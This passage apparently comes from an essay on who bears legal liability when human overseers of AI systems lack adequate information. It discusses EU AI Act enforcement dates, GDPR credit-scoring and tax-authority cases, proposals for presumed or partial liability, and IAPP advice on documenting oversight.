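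Enforcement can't settle the argument yet. The European Commission (2026) says its own and national authorities' enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that in practice enforcement depends on each country setting up its authority. But the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply until December 2027, so no authority can fine a company for breaching them before then. Negligence law already applies, so a court can judge how carefully a person in charge of a system acted, even though their employer does not yet have these duties to inform them.

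The data protection cases are more encouraging. In both credit-scoring judgments, the EU Court placed the duty to explain on the agency that produced the score, and the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority rather than its reviewers. But the GDPR mainly regulates the organisations that control personal data, so an employee was unlikely to be held responsible in these cases. A better test would be a negligence claim in which the overseer had full authority but poor information.

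Custers and colleagues propose to replace gaps in liability with overlaps. One option is to presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. Another is partial liability, under which someone might have to report a problem without being responsible for solving it. The presumption would make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability by blaming the user, but it could also make the inspector with the covered item liable, since they do owe a duty to sort the items and only lack the means to do it well. Partial liability suits that inspector better because they could be at fault for not reporting that the cover made checking impossible, but not for failing to see what was under it.

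The records companies keep to prove compliance also matter. IAPP advises deployers that they need a named reviewer with documented authority, a list of events that should trigger an intervention, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It says an organisational chart is not enough. These records would help a company show a regulator that its oversight was real. In a negligence case, they would also identify the person who failed to intervene, but they would help that person's defence only if they showed what was on the screen at the time.
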